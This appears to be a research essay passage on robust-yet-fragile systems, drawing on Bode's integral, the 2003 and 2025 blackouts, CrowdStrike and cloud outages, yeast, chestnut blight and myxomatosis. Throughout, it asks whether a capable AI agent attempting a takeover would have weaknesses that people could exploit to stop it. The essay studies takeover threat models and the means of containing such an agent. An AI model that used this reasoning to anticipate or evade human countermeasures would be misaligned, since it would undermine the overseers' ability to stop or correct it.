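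Two apparent ways to avoid the tradeoff in Bode's result depend on idealized hardware. A designer could spread the positive area so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that it did no harm, but the loop would then have to behave very precisely at frequencies where real machines are unpredictable. The designer could also use a loop whose response falls off only as 1/ω. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example in which the integral is −π/2, so feedback reduces errors more than it amplifies them. This works only if the response keeps falling off that slowly at arbitrarily high frequencies.

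The aerospace engineer Gunter Stein explained what the result means for real machines in a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*. In the printed version, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. The designer must also fit nearly all the amplification within the range of frequencies over which the hardware behaves predictably, which Stein calls the available bandwidth.

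Balancing a stick on a hand shows the consequence. A stick of length L has an unstable pole at p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a shorter stick falls faster. If the amplification is spread evenly over an available bandwidth Ω, the smallest possible sensitivity is e^(πp/Ω). Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second. The formula then gives a sensitivity of about 2.2 for a stick one meter long and about 12 for a stick ten centimeters long, so with the shorter stick, small imperfections in the person's movements become large errors. However clever the person is, they can't get below this minimum for a given stick without faster reactions.

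The designers of the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, discovered a similar problem late in the project. At some speeds the aircraft had an unstable pole at 6 radians per second, about the same as a one-foot stick. The flexing of its body and the speed of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculated that with the performance the designers wanted, errors at some frequencies would grow by a factor of at least 1.75. The aircraft therefore could not meet the military standard of 45 degrees for phase margin, which measures how much delay a controller can tolerate. Stein's prototype design achieved 35 degrees at best. Several teams looked for an acceptable controller, but none found one.

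Officials relaxed the specification for the X-29, and it completed 374 test flights without incident. A conservation law can force a system to have a thin margin, but that margin may be good enough for the job. Engineers can also ease the tradeoff by building a less unstable aircraft or faster hardware, though no controller can remove it from a given aircraft.

Stein also warns that real controls have limited strength and speed, so a controller that keeps an unstable system steady after a small push will lose control of it after a large enough one. A prototype of the Saab JAS-39 fighter crashed in 1989 after its control surfaces reached their limits, and a redesigned version crashed for similar reasons in 1993. The Chernobyl reactor was also unstable at low power, but only about as unstable as a ten-foot stick, which is easy to balance. Its control rods moved too slowly, and the operators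 had switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down in time. Better design and operation could have prevented the disaster.

### Four causes of a weakness

When a system does well on average but fails badly under some rare disturbance, four main things could make the failure smaller.

| Cause of the weakness | What would reduce it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The system is short of resources | A larger budget for protection | The extra resources |
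| The designer optimized an average | A heavier penalty on large losses | A somewhat worse average |
| The designer didn't know about the disturbance | Finding it and preparing for it | The cost of the search, and a share of the protection |
| A conservation law applies | Nothing, while the system and its hardware stay the same | A reduction in one place causes an increase in another |

The tradeoff is unavoidable only when a conservation law causes it. The other causes often occur together, and then removing one of them may be enough. In the three-disturbance example, the rare loss is large because the budget is limited and the design is optimized for the average loss. Doubling the budget halves the rare loss to 6.75, while minimizing the average squared loss instead reduces it to 7.56 with no extra budget.

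Adding resources halves every loss in the example, so the rare disturbance is still about nine and a half times as damaging as the common one. The system remains robust yet fragile, but the damage may now be small enough not to matter.

The first three causes in the table plausibly apply to AI agents. Training has a finite amount of computing power, it usually rewards a high average score, and it leaves many situations out. Developers can address each of these, and so could a sufficiently capable agent. If severe weaknesses persist, it may be because nobody has paid enough to remove them. The claim that they will persist at every level of ability needs more support than that. It needs either a conservation law that applies to agents or evidence that the price of robustness rises as fast as the resources available to pay it. (Lee and colleagues cite "no free lunch" theorems about accuracy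 and robustness in trained networks, but these depend on particular assumptions.)

### Why Bode's law does not cover a planning agent

Bode's integral is the obvious candidate for a conservation law, but it doesn't apply directly to an agent that plans. The agent's nonlinearity and its changes as it learns only partly explain why. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) proves a similar limit for any controller that acts only on information it already has, even if the controller is nonlinear and changes over time. This version of Bode's integral still requires the controlled system to be linear.

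Martins and colleagues measure a signal's unpredictability by its entropy rate, which is roughly how much new information the signal contains at each moment. The limit is that if the controller gets no advance information about a disturbance, the remaining error has at least as high an entropy rate as the disturbance. Advance information relaxes this limit by up to the capacity of the channel that carries it. One bit per time step could at best halve the sensitivity, averaged on a logarithmic scale. With unlimited capacity, the controller could cancel the disturbance completely.

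Planning depends heavily on advance information. A cyclist who sees a pothole can steer around it instead of correcting after the jolt. Similarly, an agent could read its opponents' plans, run simulations or try a risky step on a copy first, though this would help less against people who kept their countermeasures secret. Even then, Bode's law would limit only how well the agent corrected errors in a particular feedback loop. The law doesn't imply that an agent gets worse at negotiation as it gets better at programming, because those skills are not different frequencies of one signal, and nobody has shown that their total is fixed.

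An agent can also change the problem, for example by delaying a step, choosing a steadier plan or getting a better sensor, which is like replacing the short stick with a long one. Freudenberg, Hollot and colleagues show that the limits on a feedback loop depend on where its sensors and actuators are. If the loop cannot directly measure the quantity its designer cares about, there may be an additional tradeoff between reducing disturbances and tolerating errors in the model. An agent that could not measure well what it was trying to control might therefore face tighter limits than Bode's integral implies, until it found a better way to measure it.

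The law does apply to some things an agent might do. An agent that flew drones or ran a power plant's cooling system would rely on feedback loops, which would have the same limits as any others. The balancing example also suggests, by analogy, that speed matters in a struggle for control, since the difficulty depends on how quickly trouble grows compared with how quickly the controller responds. Software agents can act much faster than people, so if the analogy holds, the people trying to contain them would have the harder control problem.

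## What failures of power grids and the internet show

No conservation law settles whether a very capable agent would have severe weaknesses, so evidence from other optimized systems matters. Power grids and the internet are useful examples because engineers have improved both for decades, both withstand small failures every day, and investigators have traced some of their largest failures almost second by second.

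### A blackout that began with trees

Electricity spreads over every available path, so when a transmission line shuts off, its load immediately moves to the remaining lines. If this overloads another line, that line shuts off too and shifts an even larger load to the rest. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

To guard against cascading failures, grid operators must keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single line or generator, and after a loss they have 30 minutes to restore that ability. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that the grid in northern Ohio met this standard at 3:05 that afternoon, when it could have withstood any one of more than 800 failures. About an hour later, a cascade that started there cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

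The rule focuses on single failures because they are common. Eight hundred possible failures make about 320,000 possible pairs, and protecting against every pair would take a great deal of spare capacity. Going without that capacity makes sense if failures are independent. If three lines each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given afternoon, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. A shared cause can make that far more likely. Here the shared cause was trees, which FirstEnergy, the utility that ran this part of the grid, had let grow too tall beneath its lines.

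The trouble began at 1:31 p.m., when a generating unit near Cleveland shut down and the city had to draw more power from farther away. Shortly after 2:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed. The regional coordinator's main monitoring program was also not running, because an analyst had turned off its automatic schedule while correcting an error and forgotten to turn it back on before going to lunch.

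From 3:05, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched trees and shut off one after another. Their load moved to a network of smaller lines, which also began to fail. By about 3:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. Nobody did this, and the blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts.

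At 4:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, shut off although it had touched nothing. Protective relays disconnect a line when they detect the high current and low voltage of a short circuit. Sammis-Star was so overloaded that its relay's readings looked like a distant short circuit, and the relay disconnected the line as designed. Other relays across the region did the same, disconnecting undamaged lines and pushing their load onto the rest. Within seven minutes of the Sammis-Star failure, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The cascade stopped where denser, higher-voltage networks could absorb the surges, and where areas such as most of New England separated with enough generation to supply themselves.

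This looks a lot like highly optimized tolerance. The Task Force described power systems as fairly robust to one or two failures but fragile to several, unless operators readjust the system in between. Specialized protection that worked well against ordinary short circuits also helped the blackout spread. But optimization explains only part of what happened. FirstEnergy had neglected its trees and had not studied a known voltage problem around Cleveland and Akron, and the Task Force judged the blackout preventable. Much of the weakness came from failing to maintain the design, which is easier to fix than a flaw in the design itself.

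### A blackout from too much voltage

In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, voltage rose too high, whereas in Ohio it had fallen too low. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. A briefing on their conclusions, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

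Lightly loaded transmission lines tend to raise the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors hold it down by absorbing reactive power, a part of the electrical flow that does no useful work but affects voltage. That day, power began to oscillate across the European grid. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with an agreed procedure, but this left some lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. Reconnecting them manually took time, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

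At 12:32:57 a transformer in the Granada area disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation that had been absorbing reactive power. The voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts in Badajoz disconnected, and a second after that another 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each loss removed some of the equipment that was holding the voltage down, which made the next loss more likely. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first disconnection, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco, and the peninsula lost power.

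Spain's automatic defenses disconnected customers, as they were built to do when demand exceeds supply. That is the right response to a shortage, and it might have prevented the 2003 collapse in Ohio. But Spain's problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further by lightening the load on the lines, so the defenses could not stop the collapse.

Voltage was poorly controlled partly because most of Spain's renewable plants adjusted the reactive power they absorbed according to how much power they produced, not according to the voltage. Spanish rules had required these plants to be capable of voltage control for many years, but nobody used it, according to EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry. The system operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025, months after the blackout. Some conventional generators also provided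 less control than the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it. The safety margin was also thin, because Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 (Meyer-Tien, *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*).

Many people suspected a different weak point. Euronews (2026) reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants. Others suspected a cyberattack, which Enlit says a Spanish government investigation ruled out. Still others blamed Spain's limited connections to the rest of Europe. The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* quotes Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, as saying that doubling those connections would not have prevented the blackout. Cortinas also said that Spain's growing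 reliance on renewables played no role. That seems a little too strong, since the panel's list of causes includes the mode in which the renewable plants ran. But the fault lay in their settings, and the plants could have helped control the voltage if the operator had used them that way.

### What the sizes of blackouts can prove

Cortinas called the Iberian failure a "perfect storm of multiple factors". Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, had already objected to that phrase because it makes a large blackout sound like a freak event, when the statistics imply that one will occur now and then. They analyzed 22 years of North American records. In the western grid, the chance that a blackout exceeds a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so blackouts above 1,000 megawatts are about a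 tenth as common as those above 100. If damage is proportional to size, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts do about as much total harm as those of 100 to 1,000. If damage grows faster than size, the largest blackouts do the most harm. Carreras and colleagues estimated that the western grid's blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry more risk than its medium-sized ones.

Whether these sizes follow a power law is less certain. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman tested 24 supposed power laws and firmly ruled out seven. A power law was a plausible fit for 211 American blackouts, but only about 59 of these were large enough to belong to the tail, and other distributions fitted about as well. The researchers couldn't confidently exclude even an exponential distribution, under which enormous blackouts would practically never happen,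 and they rated the support for a power law as "moderate". Hines (2009), in *Trend Analysis of Large Blackouts in North America*, found strong support for a power law in a longer record. The safest conclusion is that very large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

As with wildfires, even a perfect power law would not identify its cause. Manning and colleagues report that the fixed-budget version of HOT agrees well with data on power outages. But that model's exponent is 1/d in d dimensions, so only a one-dimensional grid would give the value of about 1 that Carreras and colleagues measured. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues note in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) that researchers generally put the dimension of high-voltage networks above 2, which would make the exponent less than 0.5. They also describe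 an earlier test by Stubna and Fowler, in which HOT matched western American blackouts measured by lost power but not by the number of customers affected.

The main rival explanation is self-organized criticality. Carreras, Newman and colleagues argued for it in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (2004), based on 15 years of blackouts. In this account, demand grows and uses up the grid's spare capacity until blackouts become frequent. Blackouts prompt upgrades that restore some capacity, and demand then uses it up again. The grid therefore stays near the point where a small failure can spread to any size, without anyone intending it. The theory predicts that past blackouts should influence later ones for a long time. The 2016 analysis found mild signs of this in the eastern grid, but the western results were inconclusive.

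*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) gives another possible explanation for the power law, linking the sizes of blackouts to the sizes of cities. A failure that cuts off a large city affects many customers however it started. Clauset and colleagues estimated almost the same exponent for both, 2.3 for blackouts and 2.37 for the populations of American cities. If this explanation is right, we can learn very little about the grid's design from the power law.

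Whether HOT or criticality better explains an AI agent's failures would matter, because a patient attacker could find a HOT weakness and use it repeatedly, while under criticality nobody could predict which small fault would spread. The 2003 blackout had elements of both. FirstEnergy had neglected a particular hazard, and the Task Force observed that utilities had spent 10 to 15 years pushing more power through existing lines without major new construction. Histories of individual failures are better evidence of fragility than the statistics, because they show how the failures spread.

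### Where the internet is fragile

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási argued that the internet withstands accidents well but is very vulnerable to attack. They used a map of 6,209 nodes, each representing an autonomous system, which is a network under one organization's control, such as an internet provider. Most nodes had only a few links, while a few hubs had a great many. (In a 2006 map that Clauset and colleagues analyzed, the average was under six links and the maximum was 2,583.)

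Albert, Jeong and Barabási deleted nodes in a simulation and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. Deleting 2.5 percent at random, about 155 nodes, did not change this distance, because random deletions mostly hit minor nodes. Deleting the same number of the best-connected nodes, or hubs, more than tripled it. Deleting about 3 percent of the nodes, again starting with the hubs, broke the network into fragments. The result became a popular illustration of a robust yet fragile system and suggested that an attacker should target the hubs.

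John Doyle, one of the originators of HOT, and several colleagues disputed this in *The "Robust Yet Fragile" Nature of the Internet* (2005). An autonomous system may contain thousands of routers, the machines that direct traffic, so breaking one router does not remove the whole system. A router can handle only so much traffic, which it can divide among a few fast connections or many slow ones. Routers in the core need fast connections and therefore have few of them. The routers with the most connections sit near the edge, where they gather traffic from many slow users, and destroying one cuts off only those users.

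Doyle and colleagues also showed that two networks can have exactly the same number of links at each node and still behave very differently. A network with its hubs in the center carries little traffic and breaks into disconnected pieces without them, while one with its hubs at the edge carries far more traffic and is barely affected by losing them. Counting links therefore can't locate the weak point. The researchers attributed the internet's real fragility to its protocols and software. Its protocols route traffic around a machine that stops responding, but they cope much less well with one that keeps running and sends out wrong instructions.

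Four large failures since then allow a rough test, and all four support Doyle and colleagues' account of the mechanism. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers. According to the company's analysis, the update made the program look for a 21st item of data when it had received only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for that item, so the flaw had stayed hidden for months. Because the program ran deep within the operating system, its failure crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again on restarting, and people had to repair them by hand.

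Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, had a major outage in October 2025. Amazon traced it to two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses for a database service in northern Virginia. One copy was running late and put an outdated set of addresses into use. The other then deleted that set as obsolete, which left the service with no address. The database was still running, but other programs couldn't find it. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but services that depended on the database took about 15 hours to recover fully.

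Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of websites, failed on November 18, 2025. A change in database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the company's traffic-handling software, and the software crashed. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. On December 5 Cloudflare failed again for 25 minutes, when a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability exposed a different bug.

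None of these failures involved the loss of a well-connected router, but the older picture is still partly right. Many businesses depend on the same few suppliers, so hubs exist among companies, even if not among routers. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 percent of all Windows computers crashed, yet airlines and hospitals stopped work because CrowdStrike's customers are disproportionately large organizations. The accident hit important nodes almost as selectively as an attacker would have. The internet's weak points seem to be widely shared suppliers, where a software error can disrupt many businesses at once.

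### How the failures compare

Unlike these accidents, the 2015 blackout in Ukraine was deliberate. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, describes how intruders spent months inside the computer networks of Ukrainian electricity distributors. On December 23, 2015, they took over the operators' controls and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

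| Incident | Trigger | Deliberate? | Spread | Time to recovery | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | Lines touched trees while monitoring was down | No | 50 million people | Up to 4 days in parts of the US; over a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario | Congress replaced voluntary reliability rules with mandatory ones |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Intruders opened circuit breakers | Yes | About 225,000 customers | Several hours | Incomplete: attackers cut power in Kyiv a year later |
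| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty software update | No | 8.5 million computers | About 97 percent of machines within 6 days | More checks and gradual release of updates |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | High voltage disconnected generators | No | Nearly all of both mainland grids | About 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | Panel recommended better voltage control and wider margins |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Two automated programs clashed | No | Services that relied on one region | About 15 hours | Amazon suspended the automation until it could fix the flaw |
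| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized internal file | No | Websites worldwide | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 in full | Company planned stricter checks on internal files |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Emergency security change | No | About 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic | 25 minutes | Company froze changes until it had safer ways to make them |

### What carries over to an AI agent

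Six of the seven failures were accidents, which supports part of the fragility claim by showing that a highly optimized system can fail badly without a clever opponent. But these are famous cases, so they can't establish how often accidents cause failures in general. Attackers who could bring down a grid are also rare, and most have reasons not to try. An agent attempting a takeover would have many opponents, so attacks would probably cause a larger share of its failures.

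Accidents on this scale are infrequent, too. The Task Force reviewed six earlier North American blackouts between 1965 and 1998. Counting the 2003 blackout, that makes seven in 38 years, or about a 1.5 percent chance of one in any given month. If an agent failed by accident no more often than that, a month-long takeover attempt would almost certainly end before such a failure happened. This rate is too low for an agent whose attempt put it in very unfamiliar conditions, since grids nearly always operate in familiar ones. Still, anyone who expects accidents alone to stop a takeover has to explain why they would be so much more frequent during the attempt.

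Outsiders mostly looked for the weak point in the wrong place. Electricity Forum's *Ohio company at heart of blackout* reports that investigators rejected American politicians' claim that the 2003 blackout had started in Canada. Outsiders also focused on renewable energy in Spain and on hubs in the internet. Amazon is a partial exception, because critics had warned for years that too many companies relied on its Virginia region, although they had not predicted the fault itself.

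Insiders often knew more than outsiders about where these systems were weak. Lines had sagged into trees in the blackouts of 1977 and 1996. FirstEnergy's region had a history of voltage problems, and Spain's rules already called for the voltage control that its operator wasn't using. The attackers of Ukraine's grid succeeded after spending months acquiring an insider's knowledge. People hoping to exploit a weakness in an agent would therefore need long access to that agent or a close copy of it, and a general theory that it must be fragile somewhere would help them very little.

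Service usually returned within hours or days. In the older blackouts that the Task Force reviewed, outages lasted up to 13 hours in 1965 and up to 26 hours in New York City in 1977. Ontario's rolling blackouts and the last of the CrowdStrike repairs went on longer than most of the recoveries in the table. A pause of hours or days could be decisive if people used it to shut an agent down, but it would achieve little if they needed weeks to notice a takeover attempt or agree on a response.

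These recoveries also depended on help from parts of the system that had not failed. The rest of the European grid kept running in April 2025, and repair crews could work on computers and substations that software could no longer fix. An agent might have no such help if every copy of it failed together, which could easily happen because copies of one model share their flaws, just as the CrowdStrike machines shared a faulty program. But if the flaw disabled only some of the agents, the others could do the repairs.

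Operators nearly always fixed the specific fault, but similar faults came back. Investigators recommended better tree management after the 1996 blackouts, yet trees set off another blackout in 2003, and the Task Force found that the industry had no effective way to track whether anyone followed such recommendations. Cloudflare's second failure came 17 days after its first, before the company had finished the safeguards it had promised. Operators learned much faster in July 1996. A blackout hit the western states on July 2, similar conditions returned the next day, and an operator contained the problem by disconnecting customers in time. But five weeks later, a different combination of failures caused an even larger blackout in the same grid.

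Hines found that large American blackouts became no less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite the repairs. Carreras and colleagues suggest this is partly because some measures against small blackouts can eventually make large ones more likely. This is the best evidence from engineered networks that a system can stay fragile even as people keep improving it. It is weaker evidence that a particular weakness will still be there when someone needs it. Operators are most likely to have fixed flaws that have already caused a public failure, so people who wanted to stop an agent by exploiting a flaw would do best with one that the agent had not yet discovered.

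## What living systems show

Living things are the closest existing example of agents shaped by long optimization. They have evolved for billions of years, many of them against opponents that also evolve. Most have no engineers to repair them, so they give some idea of how long a weakness lasts once something starts exploiting it.

### How much a yeast cell can lose

More than two decades ago, a consortium of laboratories deleted the genes of baker's yeast one at a time. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that the cell could live without any one of about 5,000 genes, while about 1,000 were essential. Few machines would keep running after losing any one of five-sixths of their parts.

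The count makes yeast look more robust than it is. A cell that survives a deletion may still grow badly, and according to *From beer to breadboards*, every deleted gene had a measurable effect on fitness. Which genes are essential also depends on the conditions. *A comprehensive overview of yeast libraries* reports 1,105 essential genes in a rich glucose medium, where yeast grows easily. Zhou and colleagues point out that a few hundred genes are enough for minimal life in ideal laboratory conditions, but free-living bacteria often have thousands, mostly for sensing and responding to changes around them. A gene that seems redundant in the laboratory may therefore protect against conditions that don't occur there.

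Yeast also copes much less well with several losses at once, as do power grids. *An in silico analysis of robust but fragile gene regulation* notes that its networks withstand single mutations but become sensitive when several genes mutate. Single mutations happen all the time, so yeast has had ample opportunity to evolve protection against them. The deletion experiments therefore measure how well yeast handles familiar damage and reveal little about how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

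### When protection works against the body

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano argued that organisms can't simply accumulate robustness, because protection against one disturbance tends to create a weakness to another. *Metabolic Syndrome and Robustness Tradeoffs* (Kitano, Oda et al., 2004) suggests that robustness is probably conserved, like the area in Bode's integral. The paper compares the body to a modern airliner, whose computers keep it steady in rough air but expose it to software bugs that older airplanes did not have.

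Their main example is type 2 diabetes. Low blood sugar damages the brain within minutes, so the body has several overlapping defenses against it. High blood sugar does its damage over years, and the body controls it much more loosely. A historically unusual life of rich food and little exercise overwhelms that control. A defense against infection may then raise blood sugar further. During an infection, immune cells release TNF-α, a protein that makes other tissues respond less to insulin. Kitano and colleagues suggest that this keeps glucose available for the immune system and the brain. But swollen fat cells release the same protein, so in obesity this emergency response can become permanent.

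There are two proposed explanations for the lopsided control. Human ancestors may have lived mostly near starvation, so excess food was a rare disturbance that got little protection, as HOT predicts. Or natural selection may have been weak because the harm came so slowly. Either way, diabetes shows that a severe weakness can take years to disable someone, which would be far too slow to stop most takeover attempts.

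Cancer cells take over the controls on cell division that let the body regrow tissue after an injury. They can still survive and multiply, but they no longer respond to the limits that protect the rest of the body. The controls have many feedback loops and backups, and the backups make a tumor hard to kill. It still has weak points. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* reports that fragile parts of the cell cycle are targets of drugs in clinical trials. Finding such targets takes detailed knowledge of how the cell works.

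Learning from experience can also create fragility. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models an aging immune system with limited resources for fighting different infections. As memory cells specific to past infections replace unspecialized cells, the system gets better at fighting common diseases but worse at fighting rare ones. In the model this happens even if the cells don't deteriorate, although deterioration probably contributes in real people. An AI agent that kept learning with a fixed capacity might develop the same weakness.

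*Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank, 2007) describes another way hidden weaknesses can arise. Once a protective mechanism makes a trait's flaws less harmful, natural selection often favors a version of the trait that performs worse but needs fewer resources. The organism then depends on the protection. Something similar could happen to an AI agent if developers trained it alongside software that corrected its mistakes.

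Kitano later qualified the idea that robustness is conserved. *Violations of robustness trade-offs* (Kitano, 2010) argues that the tradeoff may hold only for a system that is already sufficiently optimized, and that a system with room for improvement may gain robustness without losing it elsewhere. In the three-disturbance example, a designer who had divided the budget in proportion to probability could reduce the expected loss and the rare loss by switching to the optimized division. If today's agents are still far from making the best use of their training, developers may be able to make them more capable and more robust for some time before any tradeoff applies.

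### Why energy production tends to oscillate

Cells from bacteria to humans break down glucose through glycolysis, which produces ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. Glycolysis uses two molecules of ATP before it produces four. When ATP runs low, feedback speeds up an early reaction that uses ATP, so the correction initially makes the shortage worse. The shortage persists if the feedback is weak, but if the feedback is too strong, the cell overcorrects and its ATP level swings up and down.

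Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, put this into a model with two quantities, ATP and the intermediate products of the process. Let h be the strength of ATP's feedback on the first reaction, k the speed of the later reaction, and g the strength of a second feedback on that later reaction. The process spends q units of ATP for each unit it gains, and a measures how much the first reaction speeds up when more ATP is available. After a small change δ in the demand for ATP, the ATP level y settles at a new value, and the size of the error is

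|Δy/δ| = 1/(h − a).

Stronger feedback makes this error smaller, but the system is stable only if

0 < h − a < (k + g(1 + q))/q.

In glycolysis q and a are both 1. Suppose k is 3 and there is no second feedback, so h must stay below 4. A 10 percent rise in demand then lowers ATP by 10 percent when h is 2 and by 5 percent when h is 3. At h = 4 the system begins to oscillate, so the drop in ATP can't be reduced below about 3.3 percent. Adding the second feedback with g = 1 raises the limit on h to 6 and reduces the smallest possible drop to 2 percent. Increasing k also raises the limit, but it requires more enzyme or a more efficient one, and the second feedback requires a more complex enzyme. Both use resources the cell could have used elsewhere.

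These formulas assume that the feedback has a fixed strength. Chandra and colleagues also proved a limit for every stabilizing linear controller that acts on the first reaction, however complicated. At some frequency, a fluctuation in demand must produce a fluctuation in ATP at least q/(k + qg) times as large. In the example, this minimum is one third without the second feedback and one quarter with it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a cell will ever oscillate continuously. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways* (2017) finds a similar tradeoff between robustness and efficiency in a nonlinear version of the model.

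To test the theory, Chandra and colleagues tried to create the worst conditions for yeast. They grew cells in ethanol, which lowers the amount of some of the relevant enzymes, starved them briefly and then moved them quickly to glucose without oxygen. Some of these cells fluctuated before settling down, as the model predicted, but cells grown in glucose did not fluctuate. No isolated cell oscillated continuously in any of the conditions they tried. Other researchers had seen spontaneous, sustained oscillations only in dense suspensions of yeast or in extracts from broken cells.

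The experiment is therefore consistent with the tradeoff, but it also shows that evolution has managed it well. As with the X-29 aircraft, a law limits yeast's margin, but the margin is still good enough. Oscillation may also be more than a side effect, since *Enzyme oscillation can enhance the thermodynamic efficiency of cellular metabolism* (2015) argues that it can be useful.

### Specialists that win until they die out

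Yeast has had a very long time to evolve its stability. In the simulated forests of Zhou and colleagues, the "hares" lost their protection against rare sparks because it put them at a disadvantage in nearly every generation. *Evolutionary dynamics and highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2005) extended the simulation to two connected habitats. In one, sparks fall evenly, and the forests evolve into generalists with firebreaks everywhere. In the other, sparks mostly fall in one region, and the forests evolve into specialists that protect mainly that region.

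Specialists do better than generalists in the uneven habitat as long as sparks fall where they usually do. Eventually a rare spark lands elsewhere and starts a fire that wipes them out. Generalists then move in from the other habitat, but their descendants adapt to the new conditions, lose their extra firebreaks and die out in a later rare fire. The overall pattern of sparks never changes in these simulations, so the specialists die from a kind of fire that was always possible but had not happened recently.

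Zhou and colleagues conclude that in mass extinctions, the rarity of an event may matter more than its force. They suggest that meteor impacts do so much harm partly because long quiet periods allow vulnerable species to flourish. An impact might barely affect microbes deep underground. For an AI agent, the simulation suggests that a repaired weakness could return if later training rewarded only ordinary performance.

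### Two encounters with a new enemy

*Scaling approaches and macroecology provide a foundation for assessing ecological resilience* describes the American chestnut, which had survived every enemy for 40 million years and made up a quarter of the trees in parts of the Appalachians. In 1904, observers in New York City discovered a fungus that had arrived from Asia on nursery plants. The fungus enters through wounds in the bark, makes the tissue acidic enough to poison the tree, and kills everything above the infection by cutting off water and nutrients. By the 1950s it had killed about 4 billion chestnuts, nearly all of them.

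The species still exists because the fungus does not infect the roots, which keep sending up new shoots. *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations* estimates that 431 million stems survive, but they rarely flower, and the blight nearly always returns before they produce viable seed. Because so few trees reproduce, natural selection has had very little opportunity to spread resistance, and the species is still vulnerable more than a century later.

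People deliberately released the myxoma virus among Australia's rabbits. The virus causes only a mild skin growth in its natural host, the South American tapeti, but it kills European rabbits, the species found in Australia. The first field trials failed to spread it widely because, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, they took place in dry country without the mosquitoes that carry the virus. In December 1950 it began to spread from wetter trial sites. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8 percent of the rabbits it infected, and rabbit numbers fell by more than 90 percent.

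Within two years, however, somewhat milder strains had become dominant. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* puts their death rate at 90 to 99 percent. They spread better because infected rabbits lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. Many later strains killed 60 to 95 percent. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the rabbits were also evolving resistance by two years after the release. When researchers exposed wild-caught rabbits to one standard strain, the death rate fell with each annual outbreak the population had been through.

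The virus later became more deadly again. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s that caused a lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits. Some of these strains killed faster than the original virus. The researchers interpret this as a response to wild rabbits' resistance. An opponent that keeps adapting can therefore regain the ability to exploit a weakness that its target had begun to overcome.

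### Adaptation with and without foresight

Both cases support the claim that long optimization can leave a severe weakness to an unfamiliar attack. But biologists remember them because they were so destructive, which means they don't show how often a new enemy is harmless. Both enemies had evolved in relatives of their victims. Similarly, people hoping to stop an AI agent might do best to develop their attacks on related models.

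The attacks had a large effect without wiping out either species. The chestnut survives but no longer dominates the forest, and an agent that survived in a similarly reduced state would not have taken over. The rabbits evolved resistance because a few of them differed from the rest, survived and bred quickly. Identical copies of one AI model would lack that variety.

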